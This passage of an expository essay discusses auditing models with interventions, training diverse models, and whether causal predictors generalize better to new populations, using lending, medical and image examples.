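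An auditor could wrongly accuse a lender in the same way. Suppose a network's activations differ between ethnic groups along one direction, which has no effect on its predictions, while pushing them along another direction raises the predicted risk. A learned map could combine the two directions and make the network appear to use ethnic group. Matching interventions are therefore necessary but not sufficient evidence for such a claim. The auditor should also erase the supposed feature and check whether any predictions change.

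### Eliminating candidates one intervention at a time

Causal abstraction tests one hypothesis about a system. Khanzadeh and colleagues start instead from all the hypotheses that fit the observations, and use interventions to eliminate them. Their procedure, Interventional Separation Selection (ISS), has four steps:

1. Keep every candidate that fits the observed data.
2. Find an intervention within a cost limit for which at least two remaining candidates predict different results. By default, choose the cheapest.
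3. Carry it out on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention within the cost limit separates any two of the remaining candidates.

The cost of an intervention measures how far it departs from the case as observed, such as the number of recorded values it changes.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how a lender's secret model uses debt and postcode in a region where the two always match. All four rules from the earlier Rashomon set fit the records. The auditor can edit either value for an applicant with high debt and a flagged postcode, at a cost of 1 per edit.

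| Rule predicts default for people with | No edit | Postcode edited | Debt edited | Both edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt (model A) | Default | Default | Repay | Repay |
| A flagged postcode (model B) | Default | Repay | Default | Repay |
| High debt or a flagged postcode | Default | Default | Default | Repay |
| High debt and a flagged postcode | Default | Repay | Repay | Repay |

The auditor edits the postcode, and the secret model still predicts default. This eliminates model B and the rule that requires both conditions. The auditor then edits the debt, and the prediction changes to repayment, so only model A remains.

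ISS can stop with more than one candidate left. If the auditor could edit only postcodes, ISS would stop after one edit with two rules left, model A and the rule that accepts either condition. Both rules produce the same output for every permitted edit, so the auditor would know how postcode affects the secret model's output for this applicant, but not how debt affects it.

When ISS stops, it certifies that every surviving candidate agrees with the real system on every permitted intervention within the cost limit, including those nobody carried out. This guarantee assumes that the real system was among the initial candidates. Checking whether ISS may stop requires only the survivors' predictions, not knowledge of the real system.

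The guarantee holds only if the search covers all the candidates, and their number doubles with each combination of values that the data leave open. Deciding whether a separating intervention exists within a given cost is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but the problem becomes manageable if each intervention changes only a few variables.

### The limit on what observation can show

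Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that no amount of observational data can replace the interventions. Suppose two candidates fit the observations perfectly but disagree on some share of the permitted interventions. Someone who sees only observations gets the same data whichever candidate is true, so has no basis for answering differently in the two cases. Where the candidates disagree, any answer can match at most one of them. The expected error rates under the two candidates must therefore add up to at least the share of interventions on which the candidates disagree, so at least one of the rates must be at least half that share.

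In the table, models A and B disagree about two of the three possible edits. Whatever method an auditor uses to guess the rule from the records, under some rule the guess will be wrong about at least a third of the edits on average. More records from the same region would not reduce this figure. This theorem limits how well even the best guess can predict the effects of interventions, unlike McCormick's theorem about rival mechanisms, which limits how often an analyst can pick the right one.

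The limit disappears if the missing combinations occur in the data. The image networks mentioned earlier made no held-out errors but disagreed with shape-based labels on 26% of single-digit edits. In their training data, hue never varied independently of size. When one digit in ten had a random hue, the error on such edits fell to 3% as the amount of training data grew.

### Auditing networks that look at coloured digits

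In these experiments, each image contains three digits. The digit in the pointer position selects the left digit if it is below 5 and the right digit otherwise, and the label indicates whether the selected digit is at least 5. Large digits are colored close to red and small ones close to green, so a network can classify every ordinary image correctly using either shape or hue.

To test ISS, Khanzadeh and colleagues built 18 networks in which each digit passes through its own small network, which ends in a single unit. The auditor could see 3,000 ordinary images and then intervene on an image by recolouring a digit or swapping it for one of the other size. Changing a digit from fully green to fully red counted as 1 unit of intervention, as did a swap. Two predictions counted as the same if their probabilities were within 0.05.

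With a cost limit of 0.5, ISS needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to reach a certificate, at a total cost of 4.0. Choosing at random among interventions that separated the candidates cost 5.3, and choosing at random among all interventions cost 33.9. The real network was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and every certificate issued for those images was correct. These certificates cover only recolouring, because a swap costs more than 0.5. An auditor would need a higher limit to learn how a network would respond to a different shape.

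Held-out accuracy would have been a bad way to choose between the networks, because relying on hue is an advantage on ordinary images. Networks trained on images where hue always tracked size scored 100%, while those trained on images where hue was unrelated to size scored 98.7%.

### Certificates that are void

If the real system is not among the candidates, ISS can still stop and issue a certificate, and nothing in the procedure reveals the problem. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks to demonstrate this. In every candidate, a particular unit, which appeared to encode the pointer digit, determined whether the network used the left or the right digit. In the three networks, a separate component controlled this, so changing the unit had no effect on the output.

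When the auditor could only edit images, the certificates were still correct, because some candidate reproduced the networks' behaviour. When the auditor could also set the unit directly, 97% of audits with a cost limit of 1 ended with a void certificate. ISS tests only interventions on which the candidates disagree, and the candidates were all wrong in the same way about what the unit did.

The remedy is to try some interventions at random after ISS has stopped. Twenty such checks exposed 69% of the void certificates. The number of checks needed depends on how often the certificate is wrong. If it is wrong about 5% of the permitted interventions, twenty checks have a 64% chance of finding a mistake, and about 60 checks have a 95% chance.

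The same problem could arise with the secret lending model. If the model also used the length of an applicant's credit history, and all four candidate rules ignored that variable, ISS would never edit that variable. The auditor might then certify the secret model as model A, even though its decisions also depended on a proxy for age.

The procedure would be even harder to apply inside an ordinary network. The experimental networks had one unit for each digit, but most networks spread information over many units, so an auditor would first have to learn an alignment map, which could introduce parasite features.

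### Training models to rely on different features

ISS can choose only among the candidates it starts with, and ordinary training tends to produce similar models. Some researchers therefore train several models on the same data and penalise them for relying on the same features.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, did this with input gradients. A model's input gradient, g, lists how quickly its output changes as each input changes slightly, so it is a local measure of reliance. In a later version of the method, the penalty for a pair of models is

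cos²(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂)² / (|g₁|² |g₂|²).

The penalty is 1 if the models respond to exactly the same combination of inputs and 0 if their gradients are at right angles. For example, a risk score based only on debt and one based only on postcode would have a penalty of 0.

With images, models can satisfy this penalty uselessly by relying on different isolated pixels. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, therefore added a second penalty, which discourages responses to changes that rarely occur in natural images. They tested the method on collages of four small pictures, such as a handwritten digit and a photograph of a car or truck. All four pictures indicated the correct label in training, but only one did in each of four tests.

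Ordinary training produced a model that was nearly perfect when the handwritten digit was informative and no better than guessing in the other three tests, for an average of 62.5%. When the researchers trained eight models with both penalties and took the best one for each test, the average rose to 76.2%, and to 84.8% after further training without the penalties. Models trained specifically for each test averaged 85.5%, so the other three pictures were usable even though the ordinarily trained model had not used them.

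Two other methods compare models' predictions on unlabelled cases instead of comparing gradients. D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains a new model to fit the labelled data and to contradict an existing model on the unlabelled cases. DivDis, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), trains models whose predictions on the unlabelled cases are statistically independent.

Whether DivDis or D-BAT is more suitable depends on the extra cases. Suppose that debt and postcode always match in the lender's records, the existing model is B, and the extra cases come from the second region, where debt and postcode are independent. Model A's predictions there are independent of model B's, which is the property DivDis is designed to find. But their predictions differ for only about 32% of applicants, so A would do poorly by D-BAT's standard. D-BAT would be better suited to a collection made up only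 of mismatched applicants.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) found the same pattern with images. Each method worked best with a different kind of extra data, and accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points with other kinds. Using the second-best network architecture or pretraining could lower it by another 20 points. Training more than two models brought no meaningful improvement, even though the main appeal of these methods is that a larger collection should be more likely to include the right model.

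Training for diversity can also test how robust agreement about variables is. Chak and Anderson (2026), in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, trained ten ordinary networks on genetic data from breast cancer patients and listed the 25 most heavily weighted genes in each. Nine genes appeared on all ten lists, which a biologist might take as strong evidence that those nine matter. They then trained three more networks in sequence, penalising each for using the leading genes of the earlier ones. These three had test accuracies of 82%, 78% and 81%, compared with an average of 80% for the ordinary networks. No gene appeared on more than one of their lists, so each of the nine was missing from at least two.

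Of the 75 genes on the new lists, 26 had appeared on at least one ordinary network's list, so the paper's conclusion goes too far in describing the new lists as entirely separate. A heavy input weight is also only a rough sign that a network relies on a gene. In the third network, the penalty meant to limit the number of influential genes largely failed, so its top 25 may not represent what it used. Since genes often vary together, different lists may reflect the same biological process. The result is still a good reason not to treat a gene as indispensable just because ordinary training keeps selecting it.

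### Who chooses between the models

None of these training methods determines which of the resulting models to use. Teney and colleagues reported the best model for each test, which assumes that the best model can always be picked, and Benoit and colleagues made the same assumption. In practice, picking a model requires either an expert who knows which features should matter or labelled cases from the setting where the model will be used. Neither will help if the collection does not contain the right model.

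The number of labelled cases can be small. In a task of recognising tumours in tissue images from different hospitals, the model that did best at one new hospital was usually not the best at another. Teney and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the target hospital, 1% of its total, were enough to rank the models almost exactly as the full set did.

A lender choosing between models A and B would need far fewer, provided they were the right ones. Suppose it had repayment records for ten mismatched applicants, five with high debt outside the flagged postcodes and five with low debt inside them. At the default rates in the lending example, model A would predict more of the ten correctly than model B over 99% of the time. But a lender that already used model B would have refused the five with low debt, so it would never have learned whether they would have repaid. To get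 those records, it would have to lend to some people model B rejected.

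## Whether models that use causes hold up better

In the largest test so far, models restricted to causes of the outcome did worse than models that used every available variable. Researchers often recommend using causes when a model must work in a new setting. For example, a lender expanding into a second region needs a model that will work there, usually before it has any repayment records from that region. The effect of a cause should survive changes that break other associations, and this reasoning is valid under certain conditions.

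### What it means for a model to be robust

Calling a model robust requires specifying what may change and by how much, what must stay stable, and how much loss is tolerable. Suppose the lender wants accuracy to fall by no more than five percentage points when the link between postcode and debt disappears. By that standard, model A, which uses only debt, is robust, and model B, which uses only postcode, is not. But model A is not robust to every change, since its accuracy would fall to 84% if a recession raised the default rate among people with low debt from 5% to 15%.

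A stable model can also be useless. A rule that predicts repayment for everyone is right 80% of the time in both regions, so it loses no accuracy when moved from one to the other.

### The invariance argument

The argument for using causes has four steps:

1. The outcome depends on its direct causes and on chance factors unrelated to them.
2. Other things may differ in a new population, but the direct causes produce the outcome in the same way.
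3. The model uses all the direct causes and has learned correctly how the probability of the outcome depends on them.
4. Therefore the model's probabilities are also correct in the new population.

The distribution P(Y | direct causes) is the same in both populations. Li and colleagues require a causally interpretable model to include every direct cause of the outcome and exclude the outcome's effects. They conclude that such a model is more robust than one that uses all the features.

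The second step fails if the mechanism differs between populations. Smaller classes, for example, may have improved teaching in Tennessee but seem to have helped much less in California. The third step fails if a cause is missing from the records. If the missing cause is more common in the new population, people with the same recorded causes will have a different risk there, even though no mechanism has changed.

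Even when every step holds, a model with correct probabilities can be more accurate in some populations than in others. In a region where 40% of applicants had high debt, model A would be right 89% of the time instead of 92%, because people with high debt are harder to predict.

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* applies the argument to hospital patients. The 2025 paper describes cDEEP, a model that uses only direct causes, and reports high accuracy on data that differ from the training data. In one test, the model was trained on patients admitted before 2014 and tested on later ones. The paper also acknowledges that other variables may contain information the causes do not fully capture.

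### How large a change has to be

The value of that extra information depends on how much the new population differs. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified model of skin cancer. The outcome is the sum of two causes and a random term. Each of two symptoms equals the outcome plus its own random term, and every random term has variance 1. In the new population, both causes are higher by an amount t. The first symptom is also higher by t at any given level of disease, perhaps because it looks different on another skin tone. The second symptom relates to the disease as before.

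The table gives the mean squared error in the new population for models trained on the old one. The first row follows from the same equations.

| Variables used | Error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
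| All four variables | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The model with all four variables predicts better than the model with both causes until t reaches about 2.4, which is a large change when the random terms have a standard deviation of 1. The best model after a large change uses a symptom, which is an effect of the disease, so a variable can be a stable predictor without being a cause.

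A model that uses only one of the two causes does worse than one that uses every variable, however large the change. A lender could easily end up with a one-cause model by using invariant causal prediction, a well-known method for finding causes. The method looks for sets of variables whose relation to the outcome is the same in every training population, and keeps only the variables that all of these sets share. If the training populations differed only in the first cause, it would keep that cause and drop the other.

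Kostin and colleagues point out that researchers cannot tell from the old population's records alone which sets of variables will be stable in the new one. A few labelled cases from the new population can help. Fewer are needed after a large change, because the unstable models then make obvious errors. In their simulations, eight cases were much more useful than four when the change was moderate.

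### Sixteen tests in new populations

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested the invariance argument on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with records from several populations. Nastl and Hardt trained models on some populations, then tested them on held-out cases from those populations and on cases from others.

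They used published research and expert advice to sort the variables. They called a variable causal if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected it. The larger "arguably causal" group added variables that might affect the outcome, or that affected it but might also be affected by it. They called variables anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affected them. For diabetes, the causal variables were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

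Allowing for statistical error, models with all the variables were the most accurate in every task, in both the original and the new populations. Models with the arguably causal variables came next. In seven tasks, the causal models lost significantly more accuracy in the new populations than the models with all the variables did. They lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, and they did so by predicting the more common outcome for everyone.

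In all five tasks with anti-causal variables, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new populations. This is surprising because models that used only anti-causal variables sometimes did extremely badly in new populations. Algorithms designed to learn stable relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal variables.

The strictly causal models don't fairly test the invariance argument, because the cautious selection left out many likely causes. In two hospital tasks it kept 5 of 7,491 variables. The arguably causal group comes closer to including every cause. Models using this group were no more accurate than models using all the variables, but in 15 of the 16 tasks the difference in how much accuracy the two lost was indistinguishable from zero. The study is therefore strong evidence against using only variables that are certainly causes, but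 weaker evidence that including non-causes makes models more robust.

### Explanations for the result

Nastl and Hardt may have put some variables in the wrong group, so they also removed each causal variable in turn, added single variables to the arguably causal group, and tried 500 random sets of variables for each task. Almost none of these sets beat the full set in new populations. The exceptions came from predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, where models improved without the variable for the skill being tested. That skill almost certainly affects the answer, so leaving out a cause made the models more robust, which Nastl and Hardt could not explain.

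Another reply is that the populations did not differ enough. Nastl and Hardt accept that causal models can predict better after a large change, and their own simulations confirmed it. They dispute only whether such changes are typical of the data people use. They also say the argument for causal models may well hold for predicting deaths from pneumonia among patients outside hospital, where the change is drastic because patients with asthma would lose the intensive care that had kept their risk low.

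Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that variables with no effect on the outcome can improve predictions when some of its causes are missing from the data. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the data don't include those policies, the relation between income and food stamps will differ between states. A variable that reveals something about the policies can then help predict who receives food stamps. In simulations with a hidden cause, adding more variables of this kind reduced the error.

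They also repeated the comparison on eight of the 16 tasks. The table shows average accuracy for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees.

| Variables used | Original populations | New populations | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 |

Nearly all the improvement came from adding the arguably causal variables. Adding the remaining variables gained only 0.3 points in the new populations. A simple neural network did slightly better in those populations with the arguably causal variables than with the full set (73.8% against 73.3%). These figures fit the view that the causal models did badly mainly because they were missing some causes.

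The direct evidence that hidden causes are responsible is less convincing. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much someone's population reveals about the outcome once the recorded variables are known. Seven of the eight estimates are between 1.9 and 2.1, but the true value for a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 1 bit. Even accurate estimates would not distinguish a hidden cause from a mechanism that differs between populations.

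A badly recorded cause can have the same effect as a missing one. If the lender's records of debt are accurate, the best rule in the first region that can use both debt and postcode is model A, so adding postcode does no harm. In the earlier variant with 100 recording mistakes, the best rule is model B, whose accuracy falls to 68% in the second region, while a rule based on recorded debt alone stays at 84.5%. Extra variables therefore do the most harm when the causes are poorly measured and the associations later change greatly.

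Some newer evidence favours causal methods. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to construct new variables for a model. When the researchers changed the data in ways that left the mechanisms intact, its performance fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods. On American census data, it kept 91% to 95% of its performance when the test moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. This does not contradict Nastl and Hardt, because the method uses the graph as a loose guide and does not restrict the model to causes.

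### What can go wrong when a variable is removed

Programs that diagnose heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG) often ignore the patient's age, sex and body mass index, even when these are available. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, argue that this can make them less robust to changes in the patient population. A high body mass index can thicken the heart muscle and also alter the ECG directly. The same ECG may therefore indicate a different risk in a heavier population, even though the risk for a given ECG and body mass index stays the same.

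In one simulation, a model that ignored a cause of this kind did worse than random guessing after a large change in the population, while a model that included it stayed as accurate as one built for the new population. But if the variable was associated with the disease only through a third factor, including it could make the model less robust, so developers need a causal graph to decide whether to include it. The ECG belongs in the stable model even though it is an effect of the disease, so it makes more sense to judge the stability of a set of variables than of each one separately.

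Removing a spurious variable can lower accuracy even if the other variables contain all of its information. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, explain this with an outcome y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and a spurious variable s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2, so the effect of z₂ on y can't be learned from it. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learning method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, as training often does in practice.

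Without s, the method produces the rule y = 2z₁, which leaves out z₂. With s, it produces y = z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. If α is 2, this second rule is exactly right, and removing s makes predictions worse for everyone whose z₂ is not zero. If α is −2, removing s makes those predictions better. With more variables, removing s can improve predictions for one group of people while making them worse for another.

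Khani and Liang found such uneven effects in image recognition and in the detection of abusive comments, where removing the spurious variable lowered average accuracy. Removing one spurious variable could also increase reliance on another. When they removed hair colour from a model that predicted whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, it became more sensitive to earrings. But models that kept the spurious variable became substantially less accurate when its value was changed at test time. Khani and Liang avoided most of this trade-off by using the full model to label additional cases and then training a model without the variable on those cases.

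### A theorem about robust agents

One theorem seems to support the opposite conclusion from the tests in new populations. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that adapts well enough to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. An agent here is anything that makes decisions to achieve a goal, including a program that classifies cases.

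The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose a lender must approve all applicants or none, and makes a profit only if fewer than 30% default. At present 20% default, but 80% would if everyone had high debt. An agent that always decided correctly would approve everyone until an intervention had given high debt to one sixth of applicants, when the default rate would reach 30%. An observer who knew the current rate could calculate the 80% from that switching point. At the same point, an intervention on postcodes would change the decision if postcode had any effect on default. By repeating such tests for every variable, the observer could reconstruct the whole causal graph and its probabilities.

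If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the observer recovers an approximate causal model. When the agent's shortfall is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. The theorem applies when the decision does not affect the environment and the best decision depends on what the environment is like. It also excludes some finely balanced cases.

The theorem and the tests are compatible. The theorem concerns an agent that knows what has changed and responds almost perfectly to every intervention of a certain kind, including interventions on variables it can't observe. Nastl and Hardt tested fixed models on a few existing populations. The theorem also doesn't imply that a model should use only causes as inputs. In the skin cancer example, the model with both causes has an error of 1 in every population, which is stable but three times the best possible error of 1/3, so it would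 not count as adapting well. An agent that understood the causal graph would also use the symptoms and adjust for the change in the first symptom.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge. A model that only has to work in a few similar populations may need very little.

### When the new data have the same shortcuts

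Tests in new populations can also miss a weakness. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied language models that were all trained on the same dataset, SQuAD, and answer questions by selecting words from a passage. Researchers usually test such models on datasets from other sources and assume that a high score rules out shortcuts, such as picking a phrase because it is near words from the question.

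Štefánik and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy on five other datasets and by reliance on five known shortcuts, measured as the accuracy lost on questions where a shortcut did not work. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement with the shortcut ranking was 0.70 for accuracy on ordinary held-out questions from SQuAD, but only 0.25 and 0.09 for accuracy on two of the other datasets. A model's score on an unfamiliar dataset could therefore be a worse guide to its shortcut reliance than its score on an ordinary held-out test.

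The datasets often shared shortcuts. When the researchers trained new models on two of the other datasets, those models relied on the shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. But shared shortcuts do not fully explain which datasets were poor tests, because one of the two, TriviaQA, was the best guide to which models relied on shortcuts. The study covers a single task and a small number of shortcuts, so it shows that such tests can fail but not how often.

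The same problem limits what we can conclude from Nastl and Hardt's results. Models that used all the variables may have done well partly because the new populations had many of the same associations as the old ones. That is good enough for a lender moving to a similar region, but not for a hospital planning to send patients home.

### Unstable variables and forbidden variables

A variable's stability does not determine whether a decision-maker may use it. In *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) describe robustness and fairness as requirements that a model stay the same under different changes. A robust model keeps its performance when the environment changes, while a fair one, on their account, keeps its behaviour when a person's protected attribute changes. A model can meet either requirement and fail the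 other.

A predictor can be forbidden even if it causes the outcome. A gene may raise the risk of disease in every population, and a life insurer may still have no right to use it. Sex was among the causes of diabetes in Nastl and Hardt's study, and a doctor has good reason to consider it, but an employer who wants to avoid hiring people likely to become ill does not. Other predictors are morally unobjectionable but unreliable, such as a watermark on a photograph of a carton, which may be missing from the next photograph.

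Binkyte and colleagues argue that causal graphs can reduce conflicts between the two requirements, because developers can block only the paths they consider unfair. But a path that people want to block may also make the model robust. Blaas and colleagues' advice could lead a developer to add sex to a diagnostic model. Reddy and colleagues recommend variables that reveal hidden causes, and a postcode that reveals family wealth is such a variable. They note that using information about a person's environment can be unfair, and limit their recommendation to cases where that information is not sensitive.

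A proxy can also be stable. If housing were equally segregated everywhere, postcode would match debt in every region as closely as it does in the first. Model B would then be right 88% of the time wherever the lender used it, but applicants refused because of where they live would still have the same complaint.
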